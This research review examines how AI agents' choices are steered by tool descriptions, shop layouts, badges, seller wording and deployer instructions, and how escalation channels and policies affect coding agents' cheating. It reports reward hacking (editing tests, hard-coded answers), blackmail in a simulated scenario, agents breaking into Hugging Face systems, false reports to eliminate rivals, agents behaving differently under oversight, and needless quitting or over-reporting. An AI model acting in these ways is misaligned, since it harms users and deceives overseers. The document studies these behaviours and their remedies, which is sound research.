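However, calling a tool with inflated claims is not clearly an error. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to convert five miles to kilometres and chose a converter advertised as "research-grade" over the ordinary one. The user did not need the extra precision, but nothing in the task suggests that the advanced converter would give a wrong answer. This is closer to Wang's result on how praise affects the choice between equal tools than to choosing a tool that cannot do the job. The hidden login is also a doubtful test, because the description left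 out the requirement that the agent was supposed to notice.

When Anand and Chattaraj planted all six kinds of flawed tool in every task, GPT-4.1 called the tool with inflated claims in 29% of tasks instead of 58%. But the other planted tools competed for the same calls, and the tool with inflated claims now appeared in tasks for which they had not originally chosen it. The drop therefore does not show that the model read more carefully, and so does not establish their suggestion that capable models read descriptions more carefully when more flawed tools are present.

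A wrong call is less serious if the agent notices and switches. Claude Opus 4.8 later called a correct tool in 82% of the tasks in which it had called a planted one, though there were only 11 such tasks. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 18% of its own. Across all the models, agents that switched completed 52% of their tasks, compared with 16% for those that did not. Part of this gap may arise because agents can recover from a wrong call more easily in easier tasks.

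### Separating suitability from preference

Since models are better at recognising suitable tools than at choosing evenly among them, Blankenstein and colleagues split the decision into two steps. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request. The program then picks one at random and gives the agent only that tool.

In a test with eight candidate tools per request, two to five of them suitable, the filter kept 89% of the suitable tools, and 99.6% of the tools it kept could do the job. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's average bias fell from 0.380 to 0.094. Some bias remained, partly because one weather service still received few calls. Blankenstein and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble using that service even when it was the only one available.

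A random pick is fair to providers, but it is best for the user only if the remaining tools are equally good. If one is cheaper or faster, the program should take that into account. The filter also relies on descriptions that providers write. Its near-perfect precision comes from a test in which no unsuitable tool had a deliberately flattering description. Wang's file-size example is also a reason to check numerical limits with ordinary code rather than a model.

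## Who can steer an agent by arranging its options?

Platforms have the most control over a shopping agent's choices, because they decide which products appear, in what order and with which badges. Sellers can win many sales with a single sentence, though with some models that sentence has the same effect as a price cut of only 1 or 2%. The company that deploys the agent writes its instructions, which can outweigh the influence of both platforms and sellers.

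| Party | What it controls | What it gains | Could the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Product text, price, number of versions listed | Sales | Yes, by opening the listing |
| Platform | Which products appear, their order, badges | Commission and advertising fees | Rarely, since the agent sees the list and the user sees the purchase |
| Tool provider | The tool's name, description and inputs | Paid calls, data in the requests | Only by checking which tools the agent passed over |
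| Deploying company | The model, its instructions, the shops and tools it can reach | Fees from partners, lower costs | Not unless the company publishes the instructions |
| Outsider | Extra listings, reviews | Sales of another listing, harm to a rival | Only by reading listings that the agent rejected |

A user can't tell from a single purchase whether the product's position changed the agent's choice. If a better position raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20%, half of the users who receive it would have received it anyway.

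### What a position or a badge is worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES to measure what affects an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as office lamps or toothpaste, in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page by shuffling the positions, varying prices, ratings and review counts, and adding tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" at random. The agent saw a screenshot and bought one product for a shopper with no stated preferences.

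They then fitted a conditional logit model, the method used earlier for MCP tools. Its coefficients show how much more a seller could charge after a change to the listing without losing sales:

price headroom = exp(β / s) − 1

Here β is the advantage, in nats, that the change gives a product, and s is the nats a product loses when the logarithm of its price rises by 1. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 nats and s is 1.623, so the headroom is exp(1.224 / 1.623) − 1 = 1.13, or 113%.

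| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The larger figures may extrapolate beyond the prices that the agents saw. All three models were less likely to choose advertised products, but an advertisement that also moves a product to the top row would still offset a 96% higher price with Claude and a 4% higher price with Gemini.

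The best position within a row also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, Claude the two in the middle and Gemini the two on the right. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Position effects persisted when the agents received a plain data list instead of a screenshot, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

Both people and agents are less likely to look at low-ranked listings. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did and were less deterred by a low rank, but they tended to skip the middle of the list.

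Platforms already earn a lot from placement. Amazon's sellers paid $68.62 billion for advertising in 2025, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings*. A platform that designs its own shopping assistant must also choose whether the assistant shows products that earn the platform nothing. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that hosts two of three competing products and earns commission only on those two. Shoppers without AI compare only the hosted pair, while an assistant can also show them the third.

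### What a seller can do with one sentence

Allouah and colleagues also asked a second model to act for a seller. They gave it the page and every product's sales, and it rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewrite had no significant effect in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and model, and added 9 to 24 points in the other six. Only one seller adapted its text in each test, so some of these gains might cancel out if every seller did the same.

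The same models did not always choose the better product. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude failed to choose it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15%. A seller may therefore gain more from rewriting a description than from slightly improving the product.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* shows when an added sentence most affects an agent's choice. Its experiments used ABxLab, a program that edits web pages before the agent sees them. In more than 80,000 trials, agents built on 17 models compared two products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. In some trials, one product carried a cue such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how many percentage points the cues added to a product's chance of being chosen, averaged over ten sentences.

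| Chooser | Ratings and prices differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| People | 10 | – | – |

The last two columns use the same pairs of products, so the increase between them comes from removing the price difference. Most models seem to compare ratings first, then prices, and to use the cue when neither settles the choice. When ratings were equal, a product's chance of being chosen by GPT-5 rose 76 points if it was the cheaper one.

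The human baseline comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each, all with unmatched products. In that condition, nine of the 17 models responded to the cues less than people did, so the paper's conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension is too strong for cues. Averaged over order, ratings, prices and cues, every model responded more than people did, but a strong response to ratings and prices is not obviously a fault.

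### How much extra an agent will pay

An agent that always picks the product with the cue may only be using the cue to break a tie, as with the pre-selected groceries. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, test for this by raising that product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. They call the premium at that point the cue's price-equivalent.

In one test, GPT-4o chose between headphones with the same rating and specifications. One description ended with "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o picked that product in all 144 trials. It still picked it more than half the time at a 12% premium, but less than half the time at 18%. Interpolation gives a price-equivalent, the premium at which it would pick the product half the time, of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. With "Only a few left in stock" instead,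 GPT-4o picked the product in 95% of trials at equal prices, but the price-equivalent was only 1.6%, or about $2.

A simple model shows what the measure combines:

log-odds of choosing the cued product = a − s × g

Here a is the cue's pull in nats, g is the premium in percent, and s is the number of nats that each extra percent subtracts. The agent is equally likely to choose either option when g = a / s. A pull of 2 nats has a price-equivalent of 4% if s is 0.5 and 40% if s is 0.05. If the agent ignores price, s is 0 and no premium offsets even a weak cue.

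This problem arose with Nova Micro, a small Amazon model. The first column below shows how often each model chose the more expensive of two identical products when it cost 10% more. The other columns show price-equivalents in percent.

| Model | Chose the dearer product | "Best-selling model" | Expert recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4 | 8.4 |
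| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110 | 1.9 |

Nova Micro kept choosing the "best-selling" headphones even at more than twice the price. Buecheler and colleagues attribute this to its weak response to price and decline to rank the model. But a weak response to price cannot be the whole explanation, because a small premium was enough to offset the expert recommendation.

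Claude Sonnet usually chose the product that experts recommended when prices were equal, but dropped it once it cost about 2% more.

The same method gives much lower values for position than ACES does. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price with the price-sensitive models, whereas the top row in ACES was worth about double the price with two of its three models. The likely reason is that products were easier to compare in the matched pairs. There, GPT-4o almost never paid 10% more for an identical product, which implies a penalty of about 4.6 nats. In ACES, where the products differed in many ways, the penalty for a 10% price rise was only about 0.15 nats with GPT-4.1. Most real shopping pages are more like ACES, so price-equivalents from matched pairs probably understate how much an agent could overpay.

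### Instructions, tools and outside listings

The deploying company's instructions can change how an agent treats everything on the page. In six models tested with ABxLab, telling the agent that the user did not trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of the cues, while telling it that the user valued them highly made it follow the cues nearly every time. In ACES, an instruction to prioritise price reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag. These instructions all described what a user wanted, and neither experiment tested one that served the company, such as an instruction to prefer a partner's hotels. Agents might follow that kind of instruction less readily if it conflicted with the user's request.

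The company also chooses the model. Given the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular Fitbit in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. If many shoppers use the same agent, changing its model could suddenly shift a large share of a manufacturer's sales, even with no change in products or prices.

Tool providers also want agents to choose their tools, and their tool descriptions decide many choices between equivalent tools. A deliberate attack on tool selection in *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) raised tools' share of calls from about 20% to as much as 81%.

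Outsiders cannot reorder a list or edit someone else's text, but on an open marketplace they can add listings. One person with two seller accounts could list a decoy under one name to help a product sold under the other. The user would probably never see the decoy. Influencing reviews may be more valuable, since an extra 0.1 stars was worth at least 28% of the price in ACES. In markets where agents negotiate, sellers can benefit from replying quickly, because agents tend to accept the first proposal.

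### When platforms and sellers both adapt

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Felipe Affonso simulates a market with one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. By trial and error, the platform learns how to rank products, which ones to badge and whether to show a decoy. The sellers learn how much to pay for a high rank and how aggressively to word their descriptions. The two sides never communicate, but both profit from the agent's biases. The table shows the change in consumer surplus (the chosen product's quality minus its price) compared with a market where the platform ranks by quality and sellers describe products plainly.

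| Who adapts | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the two separate effects added up, the combined loss would be 17.4%. The actual combined loss is more than twice as large because paid ranking lets poor products into the positions where persuasive wording works best. Position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4%. Affonso therefore thinks the platform is the best place to intervene, and suggests options such as barring one company from running the marketplace, its ranking and the shopping agent together.

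These losses come from a simulated agent, not from measurements of real ones. The agent is a formula that adds bonuses for position, badges, wording and decoys to a product's quality and price. The bonuses for position and badges are close to what ACES measured for Claude Sonnet 4, but the weight on price is far too low. The most expensive product costs 53% more than the cheapest, which lowers its log-odds of being chosen by only 0.05 nats. With the price sensitivities that ACES measured, the same gap would lower them by 0.7 to 0.9 nats.

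Quality also has little influence on this agent. With every bonus set to zero, the agent favours the best product over the worst by odds of only about 1.06 to 1. Its choices would be almost random, and consumer surplus would average about 0.14, below the 0.19 consumers get when both the platform and the sellers exploit the agent. The fair market's surplus of 0.30 therefore depends almost entirely on the platform promoting the best products, rather than on the agent's own judgement. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra loss from joint adaptation fell from 19.7 to 10.6 points, and a realistic weight on price might reduce it further.

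### Does some steering help the user?

A platform may know which products people return, and a true best-seller claim can be useful. Agents' choices also depend partly on whether a claim is relevant to the product. "Recommended by audio experts" affected GPT-4o's choices about as much as a 20% price difference for headphones, but only as much as a 2% difference for a coffee machine. In the basket game, following a default could also raise an agent's score when the default was good.

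Some of the steering comes from wording rather than useful information. GPT-4o would pay 22% more for headphones described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for an identical pair described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two descriptions are equivalent, so the wording alone added about $29 to what GPT-4o would pay for a $130 product. Llama-3.3-70B and Jev would pay nothing extra, which suggests that an agent can use the information without being swayed by its wording.

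In Affonso's model, consumers gained when only sellers adapted, which seems to support the case for steering. Affonso attributes this to better sellers earning more per sale and so being able to afford better descriptions, but rewriting a description costs nothing in the model's payoffs. More likely, consumers gained because the formula makes persuasive wording more effective near the top of the list, where the platform had already put the best products. If so, the gain depends more on an honest ranking than on the sellers' persuasion.

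An "Overall Pick" badge is good evidence if the platform awards it for few returns and high satisfaction, but poor evidence if sellers can buy it. The agent cannot apply the earlier test of a menu-writer's knowledge and interests from the badge alone, because the wording is the same in both cases. The more agents trust the badge, the more a platform could charge for it. Users who noticed bad purchases might leave, but without seeing the alternatives, they would find it hard to notice that a product was slightly worse and 10% more expensive.

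## Does adding a safe action make agents behave better?

Adding a safe action usually makes agents behave better, especially when the developer also tells them when to use it. In the main experiment, coding agents cheated in 24% of runs when they had no special way to report a broken task, 15% when they had one, and 5% when they also had a written policy against cheating. In another experiment, agents could file reports, but most models still cheated often until the researchers told them what to do about a faulty test.

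An agent that can only finish a task or fail may have a reason to cheat when the task cannot be done as set. Suppose one of a program's tests expects a wrong answer. The agent can leave the test failing, or pass it by editing the test or writing code that returns the wrong answer in that one case. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. In support of this picture, *Breaking Bad* (2026) found that internal signs of a task "going badly" rise before a model cheats.

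A safe action, such as reporting a faulty test to a person, gives an agent another way out of a difficult task. The lack of one may have contributed to a real incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Gomez (2026) notes in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns behind the incident.

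A safe action is meant to be used, unlike a decoy, which can shift choices among the other options without being chosen itself. Luce's rule is still a useful baseline. Under it, a new action takes share from all the others in proportion, so one used in 20% of runs would cut cheating by a fifth. A good safe action should cut cheating by more than that, because it should take its share mainly from cheating. Adding a safe action still leaves the agent able to cheat, whereas removing a risky tool does not.

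### Nine problems with faulty checkers

Gomez tested eight models from five companies on nine hard programming problems with faulty automatic checkers. Some checkers accepted only one answer although the problem allowed several, and others relied on incorrect reference data. Agents could read and edit the visible tests. A run counted as cheating if the agent changed the test files or submitted code that returned a stored answer instead of computing one.

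The experiment tested agents with an escalation channel, a policy document, both or neither. The escalation channel was a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer. The policy document prohibited test editing, stored answers and similar tricks. Each of the four conditions had 360 runs, 45 per model. The third column below leaves out runs in which the agent edited a test file but also submitted a correct solution.

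| Added | Cheating | Cheating, without edits that came with a correct solution | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 15.3% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 4.7% | – |
| Both | 5.3% | 3.6% | 26.4% |

Adding both the tool and the policy cut cheating by 78%, with no detectable change in cost or in the share of problems the agents solved (51% before, 53% after). Six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated sometimes, and one of them cheated slightly more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

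In Gomez's statistical model, the policy alone divided the odds of cheating by 4.1 and the tool alone by 2.1. Together they divided the odds by 9.2, close to the roughly 8.8 expected if they worked independently, so there is little sign that either made the other more effective.

The policy made agents report more often. It defined cheating, and when agents had both additions, the prompt told them to report any conflict between the task and the policy instead of proceeding. Gomez warns that offering an alternative is not enough. Agents could always have mentioned a faulty checker in their submitted answer, but they did so in only 12% of all runs, while they raised such a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44%.

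The tool reduced cheating by more than the proportional baseline, Luce's rule, predicts. With reports in 16.4% of runs, the rule predicts a fall from 23.6% to 19.7%, but cheating fell to 15.0%. With the policy in place, it predicts a fall from 9.7% to 7.2%, but cheating fell to 5.3%. The difference between 7.2% and 5.3% is only about seven runs.

Gomez also points out that agents cheated in only 2 of the 154 runs where they filed a report, and concludes that the tool redirects agents from cheating to reporting. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most runs involved no cheating anyway. If reporting and cheating were unrelated, about 90% of the runs with a report would still have had no cheating. Many reports must also have come from agents that would not have cheated, since adding the tool to the policy produced 95 reports but only 16 fewer cases of cheating.

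How much the tool helps depends on what counts as cheating. In 70 of the 95 runs with edited test files, the agent also solved the problem correctly, so the edit may have just fixed a faulty test. Agents almost never disclosed these edits in their answers, which is a reason to count them as cheating. If they are excluded, adding the tool to the policy prevented only four cases of cheating, too few to distinguish from chance.

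### Blackmail and impossible tasks

A 2025 study that Gomez summarises in the newer paper found a much larger effect. It tested ten models in a simulated scenario in which an agent could resort to blackmail. Adding an escalation channel reduced the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. This suggests that reporting channels can also reduce harmful actions outside programming. However, the coding experiment used a different scenario and different models, so the two results do not show that these channels work better against blackmail than against cheating.

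Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested a simpler safe action in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that no correct program could pass, and any pass meant the agent had cheated. They told agents to submit a particular phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the run.

On tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Agents did slightly worse on the original, solvable tasks when they had the option.

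The original prompt already told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but the program required a fixed number of turns, so they could not end the run early. The added option therefore seems to have helped by letting agents follow that instruction. Ending the run also removed later chances to cheat, but this probably explains little of the drop, since allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating only from 33% to 38% across all the models.

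### Is it the action or the instruction?

Gomez's experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice that came with it. The prompt included advice that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", which could discourage cheating even in an agent that never used the tool. Agents given a short instruction against cheating, but neither the tool nor the policy document, cheated in 16.9% of runs, close to the 15.0% for agents given the tool and its advice.

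Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, came closer to separating the two. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and a risk of serious harm. In one task, the agent is asked to send Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note lists two addresses. One prompt did not mention quitting, another said that the agent could quit, and a third also listed situations in which it must quit. Another model rated each run's safety from 0 to 3.

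Mentioning the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while adding the list raised it by 0.40 over the original prompt. GPT-5 quit 0.7% of tasks when it was only told it could, and 12% with the list. The original prompt already let an agent end a task by giving a final answer, so the smaller gain came from pointing out an existing action rather than adding a new one.

The strongest evidence for the instruction comes from newer models. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Every agent could submit a report. The table shows how often each model cheated in its 120 runs and, when it cheated, how often its report clearly explained the conflict.

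| Model | Cheated | Explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |

Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction to follow the specification if a test contradicts it, leave the test failing and explain the conflict in the report. In the same instruction, they told agents that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs with this instruction, and agents reported the conflict in 279 of them. In the matching runs without it, the five models that had cheated did so 88% of the time.

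The available actions were the same in both cases, so the instruction caused the whole change. This comparison was not part of the registered plan, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The original prompt included both an instruction to follow the specification and a statement that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without indicating which mattered more. Much of the cheating may therefore have been a bad way of resolving an unclear request.

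Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, also found that an instruction can reduce cheating without a reporting action. On 60 impossible tasks, a rule against tailoring code to the tests cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating from 22 cases to 1. Sonnet did not cheat in Ozer and Nti's experiment. This might be because Ghosh's tasks were harder or because the agents had no separate report to fill in.

An instruction this specific works only if the developer anticipates the problem. A developer who expects faulty tests can tell the agent what to do about them, but may not think of a missing file or two contradictory requests. A general reporting action can cover such cases, and the developer can use the agent's report to find out what to fix. In Gomez's experiment, 153 of the 154 reports correctly identified the fault.

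Requiring a report may work better than offering one. When Ghosh asked agents that had cheated for a final report, the agents admitted the trick in all 55 cases. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. But a final report only reveals cheating that has already happened, and Ghosh did not test whether agents cheat less when they know in advance that they will have to write one.

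### Too many reports

An agent could avoid cheating by reporting every difficult task, which would make it useless. Gomez's experiment does not measure this risk, because agents had the tool only on problems with faulty checkers. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks in Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment when it had the list of situations. Its helpfulness score barely changed, but the tasks were designed to be risky, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would quit ordinary ones.

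False reports matter most when real problems are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks are broken, and an agent reports 26% of the broken tasks and 1% of the sound ones. The reviewer receives 26 correct reports and 99 false ones, so about four in five reports are false.

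A fair test needs tasks on which the agent should go ahead and tasks on which it should not. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of such tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing piece of information or a tool that fails. An agent scores on a pair only if it completes the task it should go ahead with and refuses or asks for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

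The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but it was less accurate than Gemini when the right choice was to go ahead (77% against 91%) and more accurate when the right choice was to hold back (79% against 65%). A developer might reasonably give the two models different instructions about when to report.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalises both needless questions and silent guesses with a single score:

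score = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, and R is the share of obstacles that it asks about. An agent that asks 40 questions to uncover all four obstacles has a P of 0.1 and an R of 1, so it scores only 0.18. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its success on the tasks, so training can reduce the over-reporting that comes with offering the action.

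Agents can also file false reports deliberately. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents did so to eliminate competitors. A reviewer who receives reports from competing agents would need to check them before acting.

### Agents that recognise a test

If agents report problems only because they suspect a test, the benefit could disappear in real use. Ghosh found only one remark in 570 transcripts that a task looked like a test. This is weak evidence that the agents didn't suspect one, because the transcripts did not include the models' private reasoning, and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text.

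Agents with a reporting tool cheat less than agents without one on the same tasks. Suspicion alone cannot explain this difference, but the tool itself could make agents suspicious or remind them that people are watching. Gomez's tool description mentioned a "human oversight team". In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a note that a human auditor would review every file change reduced Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 runs to 26. The note also reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but it had little or no effect on the other three models that cheated.

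An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving every agent the same notice about human review and offering the reporting tool to only half of them. If the agents with the tool still cheated less, a reminder of oversight could not be the whole reason.

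## How should an agent's action set be built and tested?

An agent usually does best with a short list of tools that is very likely to include the right one, plus a way to search for others. A shorter list makes choosing easier, but the agent cannot call a tool it hasn't been shown. Developers can reduce most other menu effects with little effort, but each remedy has a drawback, and testing whether a remedy has worked can take several hundred different tasks.

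### How many tools to show

OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend short tool lists. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide offers a soft suggestion of fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and advises testing different numbers. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. Both companies offer tool search, in which an agent starts with a few tools and a search function and loads other tools when it needs them. Anthropic recommends tool search for agents with about 10 or more tools, with the three to five most-used tools always loaded.

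Long lists also make an agent slower and more expensive to run. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent reads a request. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose and call a tool when it had 120 tools. As tool definitions filled more of the context, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

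In Anthropic's own tests on large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less, so the limit of 30 to 50 tools may be too low for current models. The company's guide gives no test results for those models.

These guides recommend one number for every request. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, let the number vary. They judged lists by a chance-corrected measure called bits-over-random, which Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, had introduced:

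bits-over-random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the list includes a correct tool, and P_rand is the share expected from a random list of the same length. If one of N tools is correct and the list has K tools, P_rand is K/N.

Suppose an agent has 100 tools, and a search puts the right one among its top five results for 80% of requests. The score is log₂(0.80 / 0.05) = 4 bits, meaning the search does 16 times better than chance. If a list of 20 includes the right tool 90% of the time, the score is log₂(0.90 / 0.20) ≈ 2.2 bits. A list of all 100 tools always includes the right one, but it scores zero because a random list of 100 would too.

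The measure evaluates the search for tools, not the agent's choice among them. Showing the agent every tool scores zero, whether there are 3 tools or 3,000 and however well the agent chooses. Repantis, Singh and colleagues connect the near-zero score in the 58-tool example with agents' wrong tool choices, but showing an agent both of its only two tools would also score zero. A developer can use the measure to compare searches, but not to find the best length for a list.

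Repantis, Gawde and colleagues used the measure as a reward to train a small program that goes down a ranked list of tools and decides after each one whether to stop. The reward is −log₂(K/N) if the resulting list includes the right tool and zero otherwise, so it is highest when that list is short. With 370 functions, the program's lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one for 90.3% of requests, compared with 90.8% for fixed lists of 50. The chance-corrected scores were 5.5 bits for the program's lists and 2.7 bits for the fixed lists.

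Those results came from a search that matched keywords. With a search that compares meanings, a fixed list of five tools included the right one for 97.5% of requests, while the program's lists averaged 1.4 tools and included it for 85%. Improving the search therefore increased coverage more than adapting the length of the list did.

They also tested whether shorter lists help a model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one tool for each of 120 requests from lists based on the keyword search. They retrained the program for this test, and its lists now averaged 2.2 tools.

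| List | Right tool on the list | Sonnet picked it when it was there | Right tool picked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

Sonnet chose more accurately from the adaptive lists, but those lists left out the right tool more often. Overall, the fixed list of five was ahead by two requests, which is too few to matter. The gap in the middle column also overstates the benefit of a short list, because that column excludes requests where the right tool was missing, and the adaptive lists tended to omit it on harder requests.

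On medium-difficulty requests, where the search ranked the right tool second to fifth, Sonnet picked that tool 76.8% of the time from adaptive lists that included it and 60.9% of the time from the fixed list. But the adaptive lists included the right tool for 62% of these requests, so Sonnet picked it for about 48% of them overall, fewer than with the fixed list. There were only 23 such requests.

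### Showing only the next useful tool

A search by topic ignores timing. An agent that has to move an appointment will need the tool that updates events, but cannot use it before it has found the event. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, built a filter that takes this into account. The developer first writes down what each tool requires and what it produces. At each step, the filter does the following:

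1. It lists what the agent already knows, such as a date and a description of the event.
2. It finds every tool whose requirements are met.
3. It works out what the agent would know after calling each of those tools, and repeats the second step from there until some sequence of calls reaches the goal.
4. It shows the agent only the first tool in the shortest such sequence.

Suppose the user asks the agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. Updating an event requires its ID, which the agent can get by searching the calendar. The shortest sequence is therefore to search and then update, so the agent first sees only the search tool. Once it has the ID, it sees only the update tool.

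Suresh Babu and Iyer tested this on 102 simulated tasks with calendars, emails and files. Four models had access to 100 tools.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| All whose requirements are met | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
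| All on the shortest path | 1.9 | 99% | 2,555 |
| Next one on the shortest path | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

Showing the agent only the tools whose requirements were met worked worse than showing it all 100, even though the shorter list always contained a tool that could move the task forward. Suresh Babu and Iyer note that a tool can be usable without being useful, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because the full list had the same useless tools and more. The agent may have done worse because it could not see what would come next. With the update tool hidden, creating a new event may look like the only way to change the calendar. If so, this is a menu effect, because removing one tool made another more attractive.

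With a single tool on the list, the filter makes the choice and the model only fills in the inputs, so the 99% success rate is less impressive than it looks. The filter was also given the goal, the current state and the exact effect of every tool, which a developer of a real agent often would not have. Success rose for only two of the four models, from 48% to 94% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 83% to 100% for Amazon's Nova 2 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite already completed every task with all 100 tools. For Sonnet 4, the main benefit was a fall from 24,858 tokens per task to 1,819.

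### When the filter hides the right tool

An agent's chance of picking the right tool is the chance that the tool is on the list multiplied by the chance that the agent picks it when it is there. Suppose an agent picks correctly 85% of the time from the full list. If a filter drops the right tool from 10% of requests, the agent must pick correctly on about 94% of the remaining requests to match its original accuracy.

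Searches miss tools fairly often. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents had to search a library of 511 tools. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 found 87 to 88% of the tools used in a reference solution, and a weaker model found 70%. Some tasks had other solutions, so not every miss was an error. Agents can also retrieve too many tools. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, found 90% of the relevant tools, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant.

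Agents often fail to notice that a tool is missing. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took 1,036 tasks and removed the tools that three strong models had all used to solve them. They told nine models to stop if a task was impossible with the remaining tools. The share of these tasks on which a model carried on ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens on the tasks where it stopped and 6,000 on those where it carried on.

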